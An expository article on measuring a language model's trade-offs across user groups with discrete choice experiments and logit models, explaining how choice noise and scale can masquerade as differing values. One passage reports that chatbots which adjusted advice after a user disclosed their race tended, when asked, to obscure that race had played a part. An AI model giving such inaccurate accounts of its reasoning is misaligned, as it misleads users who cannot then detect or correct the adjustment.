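# Pooling tests for comparing a language model's trade-offs across user groups, and the problem of choice noise

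## What does it mean to compare a language model's trade-offs across users?

Comparing a language model's trade-offs across users means testing whether the rate at which it trades one thing for another, such as money for a better view, depends on the user. Suppose a travel assistant built on a language model has to book one of two hotel rooms that differ only in view and price. Room A has a harbour view and costs 190 dollars a night, and Room B has a city view and costs 150. A researcher runs the prompt many times with the sentence "the user is a student on a tight budget", then many times with only that sentence changed, to "the user is a 52-year-old woman". If the share of harbour rooms differs between the two runs by more than chance would explain, the assistant's behaviour depends on the user. The assistant may give the view more weight relative to price in one run, but it may instead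 favour the first-listed room more strongly or choose more erratically. The comparison has to separate a change in the trade-off between view and price from these other explanations.

The rate of exchange matters because neither room is the right answer. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that no choice is correct in the abstract when ends conflict, and that a person who delegates such a choice delegates the authority to settle the conflict. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) describes markets in which each agent chooses for its own user and the choices add up to market demand, so a model that priced comfort differently for men and for women could do so across a whole market.

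Researchers usually measure trade-offs with a discrete choice experiment. The chooser sees a series of choice tasks, called menus, and picks exactly one option from each. The options are described by attributes, such as view and price, and each attribute has levels, such as harbour or city for the view and several amounts for the price. The researcher varies the levels from menu to menu so that good views do not always come with high prices. *mlogit* (Croissant, 2020), an article on software for analysing such choices, uses a Dutch survey in which each person chose between two train tickets in up to sixteen menus. The tickets differed in price, travel time, number of changes and class of comfort.

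A language model can act as the respondent. In *Digital Gatekeepers*, Mao and Zhao (2025) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play an American immigration officer and choose between two invented applicants, each described by nine attributes, 10,000 times. The hotel case above follows *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* by Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), whose prompt has a slot for information about the user and requires a reply of only A or B. In the immigration experiment, personal characteristics such as gender and country of origin belong to the options, whereas in the hotel experiment they belong to the person for whom the model chooses, and the options stay the same whoever that person is. A user condition is a version of the prompt that states or implies who the user is and leaves the menus unchanged, and the choices made under it form one group.

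### From choices to weights

An experiment of this kind yields a long list of As and Bs. The bridge from that list to a set of trade-offs is the random utility model, which gives every option $j$ a score, its utility, made of two parts:

$$U_j = V_j + \varepsilon_j, \qquad V_j = \beta_1 x_{1j} + \beta_2 x_{2j} + \dots$$

The $x$'s are the option's attributes, and the $\beta$'s are the taste parameters, the weights the chooser gives those attributes. The term $\varepsilon_j$, called choice noise here, covers every influence on the choice that the measured attributes do not explain. It is treated as random. The chooser takes the option with the highest $U$. A researcher who sees only the attributes cannot tell which option that will be, but can give each one a probability of being chosen.

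The formula for the probability depends on what one assumes about the noise. If the random terms are independent of one another and all follow the same Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right), the result is the logit model, which goes back to McFadden (1972), in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*. The probability of an option is $e^{V}$ for that option divided by the sum of $e^{V}$ over the whole menu. With two options this reduces to

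$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V_A - V_B)}}$$

If a harbour view adds 1.2 to utility and each dollar of price subtracts 0.02, the utilities of the two rooms are $V_A = 1.2 - 0.02 \times 190 = -2.6$ and $V_B = -0.02 \times 150 = -3.0$. The difference is 0.4, so the probability of choosing the harbour room is $1/(1 + e^{-0.4}) \approx 0.60$, and the assistant should pick it in about six runs out of ten.

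Only the difference $V_A - V_B$ enters the formula, so anything that adds the same amount to both options cancels. Croissant concludes that a variable that is constant within a menu has no effect unless its weight differs between the options. A sentence about the user is constant in this sense, because it is present whichever room the assistant picks. Within this model, it can therefore influence a choice only by changing the weights on the attributes, any leaning towards a label or a place in the list, or the amount of choice noise.

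A single weight has no natural unit, so the 1.2 for the view is hard to interpret without a trade-off ratio, which is one taste parameter divided by another. Dividing by the price weight and reversing the sign gives the willingness to pay, which here is 1.2/0.02, or 60 dollars a night for the harbour view. If the harbour room cost 60 dollars more, each room would be chosen half the time. It actually costs 40 dollars more, so it is chosen 60% of the time. In Croissant's example, an hour of travel time has a weight of 1.5 and a dollar of cost has a weight of 0.05, so an hour saved is worth 30 dollars.

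"Willingness to pay" is a term from research on people. A language model has no money of its own, so here the term describes how the model spends the user's money. The ratio also makes sense only if a higher price makes the chooser less likely to pick an option. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) had twelve language models each recommend one hotel out of five. They would convert results into dollars only if recommendations fell at each price step, from $129 to $189 to $249. This condition held for the models taken together and for each type of traveller.

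### Fitting the weights

In practice, the researcher doesn't know the weights 1.2 and 0.02 in advance and has to infer them from the model's choices. The standard method is maximum likelihood, which finds the weights that make those choices most probable.

Four menus are enough to show the arithmetic. Each offers a harbour room and a city room, and the surcharge for the harbour room differs between menus. The probabilities come from the weights above.

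| Extra price of the harbour room (dollars) | Room chosen | Probability of that choice | Its natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | harbour | 0.69 | −0.37 |
| 30 | city | 0.35 | −1.04 |
| 40 | harbour | 0.60 | −0.51 |
| 100 | city | 0.69 | −0.37 |

The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the four entries in the third column. With hundreds of menus, this product becomes too small to work with, so statisticians add up the logarithms instead. The sum, here −2.29, is called the log-likelihood. It would reach its maximum of zero only if the weights had predicted every choice with certainty. The odd choice in the second row, where the assistant turned down a cheap harbour view and then accepted a more expensive one, lowers the sum almost as much as the other three choices together.

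If the view counts for only 0.6, which makes it worth 30 dollars, the log-likelihood is −2.31. If nothing counts and every choice is a coin flip, it is −2.77. The 60-dollar weights fit better than either, but the margin is so small that four choices are hardly enough to distinguish a 60-dollar view from a 30-dollar one. This is why the experiments are large. Reusens and colleagues used 240 menus for each prompt, and Baig and colleagues used 3,024 for each model in the main part of their study.

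A log-likelihood means little by itself because it becomes more negative with each choice added to the data. Croissant's model of how people travel between Ontario and Quebec has a log-likelihood of −1,951, which doesn't mean the model is bad. The gap between the log-likelihoods of two models fitted to the same choices is informative, and the likelihood-ratio test, a standard way to look for a difference between user conditions, uses this gap. The researcher fits one set of weights to all the conditions together, then a separate set for each condition, and checks whether the separate weights raise the log-likelihood by more than chance would.

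### Frequency, consistency and weight

"The model treats these users differently" can mean that a user condition changes how often the model picks some option, how consistently it chooses, or how it weighs one attribute against another. These changes are easy to confuse because they all appear in the same list of A-or-B choices. If a value is the rate at which the chooser gives up one good thing to get another, only the change in how the model weighs attributes concerns values.

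Choice frequencies are the easiest measure to observe and the least informative. If the weights under a second user condition are 2.0 for the view and −0.04 for a dollar, the difference in utility on the original menu is still 2.0 − 1.6 = 0.4, and the assistant still picks the harbour room 60% of the time. But the view is now worth 50 dollars instead of 60, so a researcher with only this menu would wrongly report that the user makes no difference. If the price of the harbour room rises to 205 dollars, the assistant picks it 52% of the time under the first condition and 45% under the second. Frequencies can also differ when the trade-off is the same. If the second user description only strengthens position bias, the tendency to choose an option because of its label or place in the menu, the assistant picks Room A more often even though the weights on view and price haven't changed.

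Frequencies can show that a model's recommendations depend on the user's identity, but not which trade-offs changed. Gan and Dong (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, gave three language models a user's film or music history, then added a sentence stating the user's gender, age group or both. They scored how far the new list of twenty titles departed from the old one, with 0 meaning identical lists. The departure averaged between 0.52 and 0.64, but rewording the instruction without mentioning identity already produced 0.45 to 0.61. The identity sentence added between 0.03 and 0.08. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the lists also moved towards titles that were especially popular within the user's group, which would not be expected from random variation. The identity sentence therefore had a directed effect, though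 a small one by their measure. What the effect consists of remains open, since a list of titles does not show which features of a film gained or lost weight.

Consistency is a separate property. Baig and colleagues put 108 of their hotel menus to eleven of the models five times each. Eight models named the same hotel every time. The least consistent, the small model Phi-3-mini, gave its most common answer in 81% of the repetitions. Nobody would say on that account that Phi-3-mini cares less about cleanliness or price. It may weigh them just as the others do and apply the weights less reliably. (Nor does perfect repetition prove that choice noise is absent, for a model can give the same answer five times for a reason that none of the measured attributes captures.)

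In the same study, the experimenters lowered the temperature, which controls how randomly a language model samples its next token, from 0.7 to 0. The scale of the logit coefficients, a factor that multiplies all the weights at once, changed, but the trade-offs hardly did. The effect of a top guest rating relative to the effect of a high price went from −1.07 to −1.06. If a change of user had produced the same pattern, it would have been wrong to call it a change of values.

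When the weights themselves differ between users, the ratios between them can differ too. Baig and colleagues described the traveller as a business guest, a family or an environmentally minded couple, and worked out what each hotel feature was worth in dollars a night. (They took these figures from changes in the probability of a recommendation rather than from logit coefficients, but the ratios work the same way.) An eco-certificate was worth 65 dollars for the couple, 37 for the family and 39 for the business guest. A top rating was worth 135, 98 and 153 dollars, respectively. The certificate was therefore worth about half as much as a top rating for the couple, but only about a quarter as much for the business guest. An overall rise or fall in randomness could not produce this difference, because it would leave the ratio between the two features unchanged.

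### Descriptions that carry a preference and descriptions that carry an identity

Whether such a difference is a fault depends on what the model was told about the user. In the hotel experiment, the family said "we are watching our budget on this trip", and the couple said that sustainability mattered to them. The student in the study by Reusens and colleagues wants to travel as cheaply as possible. These descriptions state preferences, and a good assistant's weights should respond to them, though one can still ask whether the weights moved too far.

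Gan and Dong instead use sentences such as "The user's profile: gender is female", which state a fact about the user but express no wish and give no instruction. If such a sentence changes the price the model puts on a harbour view, the change comes from whatever the model associates with women rather than from a preference the user expressed, so it needs a justification.

Tastes do differ on average between groups, and a good agent uses what it knows, so there is a reasonable case for letting a user's group influence a model's recommendations. But the average may be a poor guide to an individual, especially when the prompt already contains better evidence about her. In Gan and Dong's experiment, the prompt included 25 films or songs that the user had liked. When they reordered the recommendation lists to reduce the shift towards the group's favourites by 62%, the share of lists containing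 something the user later liked rose from 0.84 to 0.88, while a measure that also rewards good ordering fell slightly, from 0.496 to 0.487. This is not a clean test, because their procedure did more than undo the effect of the identity sentence, but it gives little support to the idea that the group's tastes were helping.

Many descriptions fall in between. "The user is a student", without any mention of money, names an identity but strongly suggests a budget. How the user discloses an identity matters too. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) compared requests for advice on universities and neighbourhoods in which the user said "keep in mind, I am Black" with requests that only mentioned, say, volunteering for an organisation that mainly serves Black communities. Only the outright statement can fairly be read as a request to take race into account.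 Inferring the user's race from the passing mention may also be wrong, since people of any background volunteer. The chatbots of that time adjusted their recommendations in both cases, more strongly after the outright statement. When the user asked afterwards whether race had played a part, their answers tended to obscure that it had, so a user who never wanted the adjustment would have had no good way to find out about it.

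## Why can noisier choices look like different values?

A fitted logit coefficient measures how strongly an attribute affects choices relative to everything else that affects them. If an assistant chooses more erratically for one user than for another, all of its coefficients for that user will be smaller, even if it trades price against comfort at the same rate for both. To a researcher comparing the two sets of coefficients, price and comfort will both seem to matter less for that user.

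### Only the product of scale and taste shows

The logit formula applied to the two hotel rooms gave the choice noise a fixed size. To let that size vary, one gives the random terms a Gumbel distribution with variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon_j) = \frac{\pi^2}{6\lambda^2}$$

where $\lambda$ is the scale. The standard deviation of the noise is about $1.28/\lambda$, so a chooser with twice the scale has half the noise. Now multiply the utility of every option in the menu by $\lambda$:

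$$\lambda U_j = \lambda V_j + \lambda \varepsilon_j$$

The option with the highest utility is still the highest after this step, so the choice stays the same. But the new random term, $\lambda\varepsilon_j$, has variance $\pi^2/6$ whatever the value of $\lambda$, and this is the standard case for which the original formula holds. For two options the probability becomes

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda (V_A - V_B)}}, \qquad \lambda V_j = (\lambda\beta_1) x_{1j} + (\lambda\beta_2) x_{2j} + \dots$$

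The scale $\lambda$ and the taste parameters $\beta$ enter the model only as products. A logit fit therefore estimates the coefficients $\theta = \lambda\beta$, and no amount of data can separate the two factors. In *Note on the scale parameter*, Bierlaire gives this as the reason researchers usually set the scale to 1 and report the coefficients as if they were tastes. He adds that the scale still exists even though it can't be estimated.

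In the hotel example, if the assistant's tastes double, to 2.4 for the harbour view and −0.04 for a dollar, the difference in utility between the two rooms rises from 0.4 to 0.8, and the assistant picks the harbour room 69% of the time instead of 60%. If its tastes stay the same but the standard deviation of the noise halves, the scale rises from 1 to 2. The difference of 0.4 is then multiplied by 2, and the assistant again picks the harbour room 69% of the time. The two changes also have the same effect on every other menu. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (2026) treats all combinations of weights and noise that differ by a common factor as the same model, because they imply the same probabilities.

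Setting the scale to 1 is harmless within a single group, since all the coefficients share the same unit, but it causes problems when a researcher does it for two groups and then compares their coefficients. Kuha and Mills (2017), in *On Group Comparisons with Logistic Regression Models*, liken this to measuring one group in inches and another in centimetres and treating the numbers as if they were in the same unit. Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison of Multinomial Logit Models*, had already pointed out that two data sets with identical underlying utilities must yield coefficients of different sizes if their error variances differ, and that marketing researchers did not generally recognise this.

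### Three users and two menus

Suppose the assistant chooses hotels for three users, A, B and C, and the researcher has enough choices for each user that sampling error is negligible. Cost is in tens of dollars a night and quality is in points of guest rating. Each menu has two hotels, one better and more expensive than the other.

| | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient on cost | −0.8 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
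| Coefficient on quality | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Menu 1: better hotel costs 1 more, has 4 more quality | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Menu 2: better hotel costs 2 more, has 2 more quality | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Trade-off ratio (quality over cost, sign reversed) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |

The two menu rows give the probability that the assistant picks the better hotel. For user A in menu 1, the better hotel's extra cost lowers its utility by 0.8 and its extra quality raises it by 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. The difference in utility is therefore 0.8, which the logit formula converts to a probability of 0.69. For B, both effects are half as large, so the difference is 0.4 and the probability is 0.60. For C, the cost still lowers utility by 0.8 but the quality raises it by only 1.2, so the difference and the probability are the same as for B.

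In menu 1, the assistant picks the better hotel less often for B and C than for A, and equally often for B and C. A researcher who has only this menu cannot tell that B's choices are compatible with A's tastes and more noise, while C's are not. Menu 2 distinguishes the two cases because the better hotel is now a poor bargain. The assistant picks it with probability 0.31 for A, 0.40 for B, and 0.27 for C, who benefits less from the quality. Extra noise makes the assistant miss good bargains and accept bad ones more often, whereas a lower weight on quality makes it refuse the better hotel more often in both menus.

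Two menus are enough here because they sell quality at different prices, 2.50 dollars a point in menu 1 and 10 dollars a point in menu 2. If menu 2 had offered 8 more points for 20 dollars more, at the same 2.50 dollars a point, it would have doubled every utility difference in menu 1. B and C would then have tied again, this time at 0.69. With properly chosen menus, the researcher can work backwards from the probabilities to both coefficients. The logarithm of the odds (the probability of choosing the better hotel divided by the probability of choosing the other) equals the difference in utility. For user B this gives one equation from each menu:

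$$\theta_{\text{cost}} + 4\,\theta_{\text{quality}} = 0.4, \qquad 2\,\theta_{\text{cost}} + 2\,\theta_{\text{quality}} = -0.4$$

The only solution is −0.4 for cost and 0.2 for quality. For user C, the right-hand sides are 0.4 and −1.0, and the solution is −0.8 for cost and 0.3 for quality.

Based on the trade-off ratios, a point of quality is worth half a unit of cost, or 5 dollars, for both A and B, and 3.75 dollars for C. *logitr* (2022), an article on software for such models, recommends using this kind of figure to compare data sets because it does not depend on the size of the error.

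Even the correct coefficients don't show whether the assistant weights quality less for C than for A or weights cost more. C has the same cost coefficient as A and a lower one for quality. If the two users have the same scale, the assistant weights cost equally for both and quality less for C. But if the scale for C is 0.75, the tastes behind C's coefficients are about −1.07 for cost and 0.4 for quality, so the assistant weights quality equally for both and cost more for C. In either case, the assistant gives up less money for a point of quality for C than for A.

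The assistant might instead care half as much about both cost and quality for B. The choices fit this explanation as well as they fit more noise, because the statistical model doesn't measure how much the assistant cares separately from the noise. Under either explanation, the rate of exchange between cost and quality is the same for A and B.

### The pattern that noise leaves

A pure difference in scale multiplies all coefficients by the same number. B's cost and quality coefficients are both 0.5 times A's. C's cost coefficient equals A's, but C's quality coefficient is 0.75 times A's, so no single factor converts A's coefficients into C's. If the model includes a term for position bias, the same factor has to apply to that term.

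With two options, a change in noise moves each choice probability towards or away from one half. More noise lowers a probability of 0.69 and raises a probability of 0.31, but neither crosses one half. Bierlaire's note shows that a scale near zero makes every option equally likely, while a very large scale makes the chooser take the best option every time. With three or more options, more noise moves the probabilities towards an equal share for each option, but not always directly. As noise grows, an option that is a close second may first gain choices from the best option and then lose some to the worst.

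More noise can move a choice probability toward one half but not past it, so a reversed majority is strong evidence of different tastes. On one menu, the better hotel costs 40 dollars more and has 9 more points of quality, or about 4.44 dollars a point. That is less than a point is worth for A and B, but more than it is worth for C. The assistant picks the better hotel with probability 0.60 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.38 for C. More noise could lower A's 0.60 to 0.50, but not to C's 0.38. Allison (1999) similarly notes in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* that a difference in noise cannot explain a change in a coefficient's sign.

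This holds only if the noise is equally large in all the menus one group faces. Kuha and Mills show that, even within one group, a coefficient can have the wrong sign when the attribute itself changes the amount of noise. Suppose a hotel has a utility advantage of 1 for the assistant, which therefore picks it 73% of the time. Free breakfast adds another 0.5, but its long description doubles the standard deviation of the noise. The total advantage of 1.5 is then equivalent to only 0.75 at the original noise level, and the assistant picks the hotel 68% of the time. A logit fit would give breakfast a coefficient of −0.25, even though breakfast makes the assistant value the hotel more.

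With a single attribute, the pattern can't distinguish different tastes from different amounts of noise. One coefficient is always some multiple of another, so any two groups whose coefficients have the same sign could have equal tastes and unequal noise. *How Indecisiveness in Choice Behaviour affects the Magnitude of Parameter Estimates*, a study of colour perception, shows that such a coefficient may have little to do with liking anything. In the first of two experiments, one person looked at pairs of coloured boxes and clicked on the redder one 6,100 times. The difference in redness varied, and the person was wrong 9% of the time on average. A logit fitted to such choices gives redness a positive coefficient, which reflects eyesight and attention. A more careless viewer would get a smaller coefficient without valuing red any less.

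An experiment that varied only the price of two otherwise identical rooms would have the same defect. If the price coefficient were −0.04 for a student and −0.02 for an executive, the model might give price more weight when choosing for the student, or it might just choose more consistently for the student. With two attributes, there is one trade-off ratio to compare, and with nine there are eight. Each additional ratio gives another chance to detect a difference in tastes, and makes it less likely that proportional coefficients are a coincidence.

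### Comparisons that the confound spoils

The most direct mistake is to compare raw coefficients. The assistant's cost coefficient is −0.8 for A and −0.4 for B, so a researcher might report that the assistant is half as sensitive to price when it shops for B. The colour study warns marketers about this mistake, in which a company concludes that one customer segment is less sensitive to price when that segment's choices are only noisier.

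Choice noise also affects odds ratios, although their plain meaning makes them look safer. An odds ratio, $e^{\theta}$, is the factor by which one more unit of an attribute multiplies the odds of choosing an option. Another point of quality multiplies the odds by 1.49 for A and by 1.22 for B. B's odds ratio is the square root of A's because B's scale is half as large, so the difference doesn't show that quality matters less to B. Mood (2010), in *Logistic Regression*, objects for this reason to treating odds ratios as measures of substantive effects and to comparing them across groups.

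Fitting one model to all the groups and adding interaction terms, which let a coefficient differ between groups, is common but doesn't solve the problem. As Allison notes, a model in which the group interacts with every variable is equivalent to separate models for the groups. With A as the reference, the interaction of user B with cost is +0.4 and the interaction with quality is −0.2. Given enough data, both will be highly significant, and they will look like two separate changes of values. Allison's algebra also shows that when two groups differ only in noise, each interaction has the same ratio to its main effect. For B, that ratio is −0.5 for both attributes. For C, the interactions are 0 for cost and −0.1 for quality, so the ratios differ, at 0 and −0.25.

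Researchers can easily be misled when a coefficient is significant for one group but not for the other. Suppose that the standard error of the quality coefficient is 0.12 for both users. A's coefficient of 0.4 is then 3.3 standard errors from zero, which is significant, while B's 0.2 is only 1.7 standard errors from zero and misses the usual threshold of 1.96. It would be wrong to report that quality influences the assistant's choices for A but not for B, because the assistant pays 5 dollars per point of quality for both users and its choices for B are only noisier. The researcher would need roughly four times as many choices for B to measure B's coefficient with the same relative precision as A's.

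Allison's example has several of these problems. He studied the promotion of 301 male and 177 female American biochemists from assistant to associate professor, and fitted a separate logit model for each sex. Each published article raised the odds of promotion by about 8% for men and about 4% for women, a statistically significant difference. The selectivity of the college where a scientist had studied was significant for men but not for women. Departments therefore appeared to reward women less for the same work.

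But the coefficients for women were smaller than those for men on every variable, with ratios between 0.25 and 0.86. Extra noise for women would produce this pattern, and Allison had a reason to expect it, since women's careers in that period were more varied and factors missing from his data may have mattered more for them. Noise alone would make the ratios equal, and they are far from equal, though they are also imprecise with samples of this size. Once Allison allowed for unequal noise, the gap in the return to articles was no longer significant. The gap between 8% and 4% is therefore weak evidence that departments treated the sexes unequally. This result doesn't show that departments treated them equally, and Allison himself warns against drawing substantive conclusions from such a reduced set of variables.

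Gotthardt and Steglich (2026), in *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model*, find that researchers who model changes in friendship networks still regularly publish comparisons of coefficients between data sets, although such comparisons are mostly inappropriate. These models use the same logit formula.

Kuha and Mills think sociologists have worried too much about this confound. In their view, it matters only to researchers interested in the hidden continuous quantity behind a yes-or-no outcome. Researchers who want to know how often people get promoted, vote or fall ill can compare those outcomes directly, and whatever makes the outcomes less predictable in one group is part of what they are studying. Kuha and Mills examined 84 articles that cited Mood and analysed a yes-or-no outcome, and found a hidden quantity of plausible interest in only 17% of them.

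The objection is sound for claims about frequencies. If the question is how often the assistant books the expensive hotel for B, the answer is 60%, whatever the reason. But Kuha and Mills themselves list models of economic choice among the exceptions, because there the researcher wants to know the hidden quantity, which is the difference in utility between two products. A claim that an assistant values quality less for one user than for another is a claim about utility, so the confound applies to it.

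### Influences that nobody measured

The scale falls when a chooser is inconsistent or makes mistakes, but it also falls when the researcher's model leaves out something that systematically influences the choices. In a logit model, leaving out a variable that affects the choices shrinks the other coefficients even if that variable is unrelated to the ones in the model, whereas the same omission would not bias the coefficients in a linear regression.

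Mood demonstrates this with artificial data in which the chance of going to university depends on intelligence and on sex, and the two are uncorrelated. The coefficient on intelligence is 0.80 when the model leaves out sex and 0.99 when it includes it. Intelligence has the same influence in both cases. But a logit model assumes that the unexplained part of the outcome has a fixed variance, so when there is more left to explain, the coefficients have to shrink instead. For an omitted variable $x_2$ that is unrelated to the others, Mood gives the approximation

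$$\theta_1 \approx \beta_1 \sqrt{\frac{3.29}{3.29 + \beta_2^2 \operatorname{Var}(x_2)}}$$

where 3.29 is $\pi^2/3$, the variance of the difference between two standard Gumbel terms. The square root plays the part of the scale. It is the same for every measured attribute, so the coefficients shrink together and their ratios survive.

To measure the effect, Mood simulated 1,000 data sets of 10,000 observations each, in which the true coefficient was 1 and the omitted variable had a standard deviation of 1. The average estimate was 0.95 when the omitted variable's coefficient was 0.5, 0.84 when it was 1, and 0.61 when it was 2. The formula gives 0.97, 0.88 and 0.67. It somewhat understates how much the estimate shrinks because omitting a variable changes the shape of the noise as well as its size.

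The same thing can turn user A into user B. Suppose that, when it chooses for A, the assistant also has a liking for one hotel chain that is worth 2 units of utility, or 25 dollars a night. One hotel in every menu belongs to the chain, and it is the better hotel half the time. The researcher shows the names of the hotels in the prompt but does not include them in the model. In menu 1, the better hotel's advantage of 0.8 becomes 2.8 when it belongs to the chain and −1.2 when the other hotel does. The probabilities are 0.94 and 0.23, and they average 0.59. In menu 2, the average is 0.41. These are almost exactly the figures for B, although the assistant's tastes for cost and quality are still A's and its choices have become no more erratic. (The likeness is not perfect over all possible menus, since a liking that is either present or absent does not have the smooth distribution that the logit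 model assumes.)

A difference in scale between two user conditions can therefore come from a difference in values about an attribute that the researcher did not record. *Experimental measurement of preferences in health care using best-worst scaling (BWS)* states that the error term includes people's individual preferences for unobserved attributes. Suppose the hotel descriptions mention a swimming pool, and the assistant looks for one only when the user has children. The coefficients on cost and quality will both be smaller for families, by roughly the same proportion, even though the assistant makes the same trade-off between cost and quality for all users. Its preference for pools will look like noise until the researcher adds the pool to the model.

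## Where does choice noise come from in a language model?

In studies of people, choice noise is the variation in choices that the researcher cannot explain. In a language model, part of it has a known source, because the software draws each word at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The rest comes from how the model responds to the prompt. Using the same temperature for every user therefore removes one cause of unequal scale but not the others.

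### From scores to an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step it computes a score $u_i$ for every token in its vocabulary. The software divides the scores by the temperature $\tau$ and converts them into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{u_k/\tau}}$$

Engineers call the scores logits, while choice researchers use "logit" for the probability formula. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) warn about this overlap in *The Token Not Taken*. They also work through an example in which a customer-support assistant has four possible next tokens, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. With these scores held fixed, the top token's probability is 0.64 at a temperature of 1, rises to 0.87 at 0.5, and falls to 0.45 at 2.

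If the model has to answer A or B and gives almost no probability to anything else, this becomes the two-option logit formula, with $(u_A - u_B)/\tau$ as the difference in utility. Halving the temperature therefore has the same effect as doubling the scale. If the harbour room scores 0.4 higher than the city room, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises its share of choices from 60% to 69%.

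### Temperature as the scale of the noise

Buchanan and Foster prove that this rule is exactly a random utility model:

$$U_i = u_i + \tau\varepsilon_i$$

The score is the systematic part of utility, the $\varepsilon_i$ are independent standard Gumbel terms, and the temperature sets the size of the noise. This follows from the earlier rescaling, with $1/\tau$ replacing $\lambda$. As Hydari and Iqbal describe, the software draws a single pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and looks up which token's interval contains it. It doesn't draw a Gumbel term for each token, but a given token has the same probability under both procedures, so no amount of choice data would reveal which one was used.

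To get from scores to tastes, Buchanan and Foster assume that the scores are a stretched and shifted version of an underlying utility $V$:

$$u_i = \kappa V_i + \zeta$$

The shift $\zeta$ is the same for all tokens in a prompt and cancels. The factor $\kappa$ is positive and converts units of utility into units of score. The probability of answering A then depends on $(\kappa/\tau)(V_A - V_B)$, so the scale of the logit model is

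$$\lambda = \frac{\kappa}{\tau}$$

A researcher can set $\tau$ but not $\kappa$, which depends on how far apart the model's scores are for a given difference in utility.

The word "exactly" applies only to one prompt at a time. Any scores for a single menu can be treated as utilities. Whether the same tastes explain the scores for hundreds of menus is an empirical question, and most of the noise discussed below arises because the fit is only approximate.

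### Two estimators and one ratio

Buchanan and Foster had models choose between two investment portfolios, each described by its expected return $\mu$ and its standard deviation $\sigma$, both in percent. They used the utility function

$$V = \mu - \rho R, \qquad R = \mu^2 + \sigma^2$$

where $\rho$ measures risk aversion. (They write $\beta$ for it.) The weight on return is fixed at 1, so $\rho$ is already a trade-off ratio: the return that the model gives up to avoid one more unit of $R$.

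With open-weight models, whose internal parameters are public, the researcher can read the scores for A and B directly. The gap between them in a given menu is

$$\Delta u = \alpha + \kappa\,\Delta\mu - \kappa\rho\,\Delta R + \eta$$

where $\alpha$ is the position bias and $\eta$ is whatever the utility function fails to explain. An ordinary linear regression gives the coefficients $\kappa$ and $-\kappa\rho$. Dividing the second by the first and reversing the sign gives $\rho$. Temperature plays no part, because the model computes the scores before the software divides them.

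Most companies hide the scores of their proprietary models, so the researcher has to ask the same question many times and fit a logit model to the answers. The coefficients are then $\kappa/\tau$ and $-\kappa\rho/\tau$, and the same division gives $\rho$. A researcher who knows the temperature $\tau$ can also recover $\kappa$ by multiplying the first coefficient by $\tau$, but otherwise the two cannot be separated. Both methods recover the trade-off $\rho$ because the unknown factor, $\kappa$ or $\kappa/\tau$, multiplies both coefficients and cancels in the ratio.

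The study covered seven open-weight and five proprietary models available in June 2026, including Gemma 4, Llama 3.1, GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. All answered with a single token, without reasoning first, at a temperature of 1. The portfolios had expected returns from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. The main estimates used 680 menus for the open-weight models and 400 for the proprietary models. Each menu also appeared with its two portfolios swapped.

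Every model was risk averse, with $\rho$ between 0.003 and 0.011. If a portfolio's standard deviation rises from 10% to 20% and its expected return stays the same, utility falls by about as much as if the return had dropped by 0.9 percentage points for Qwen 3 8B and 3.4 points for Ministral 3 8B. $\kappa$ varied much more across models, from 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.48 for Gemma 4 31B.

Two models can have similar risk aversion but very different $\kappa$. Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 70B have risk aversion of 0.0045 and 0.0048, but Gemma's $\kappa$ is nine times as large. When one portfolio has a utility advantage of 1, Gemma picks it 81% of the time and Llama 54% of the time, counting only answers of A or B. The temperature was 1 for both.

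Fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's parameters through further training, can change the scale $\kappa$ directly, without any change in temperature. Buchanan and Foster trained three otherwise identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B towards $\kappa$ values of 1, 2 and 4, and later measured 1.00, 2.00 and 3.99.

### A new user description is a new prompt

Equal scale at equal temperature requires $\kappa$ to be the same for all the prompts being compared. Buchanan and Foster assume this explicitly, so that utility differences remain comparable across their menus. The assumption is reasonable when only the figures for return and risk change between prompts. It is less secure when comparing users, because a sentence about the user changes the text around every menu. $\kappa$ may therefore differ between user conditions even when the temperature, and so $\tau$, is fixed.

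Their own checks give reason to doubt that $\kappa$ stays constant. They repeated the experiment on the same grid of portfolios with two other wordings, one that listed the figures compactly and one that used neutral synonyms such as "select" for "choose". Neither wording included any information about the user.

| Model | κ, original | κ, compact | κ, neutral | ρ × 1,000, original | ρ × 1,000, compact | ρ × 1,000, neutral |
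|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.48 | 1.16 | 1.47 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.115 | 0.111 | 11.4 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 0.020 | 0.030 | 9.1 | 0.2 | 5.8 |

For Gemma, the compact wording lowered $\kappa$ by 22% and left risk aversion within 1% of its original value, which is almost a pure change of scale. For Qwen, the neutral wording lowered $\kappa$ by 40% and raised risk aversion by 17%. Ministral's scale changed little, but its risk aversion fell by more than half. The standard errors are far too small to explain these shifts. A change of wording at a fixed temperature can therefore alter the scale, the trade-off or both, but Buchanan and Foster did not vary the user, so their results don't show how much $\kappa$ depends on a user description.

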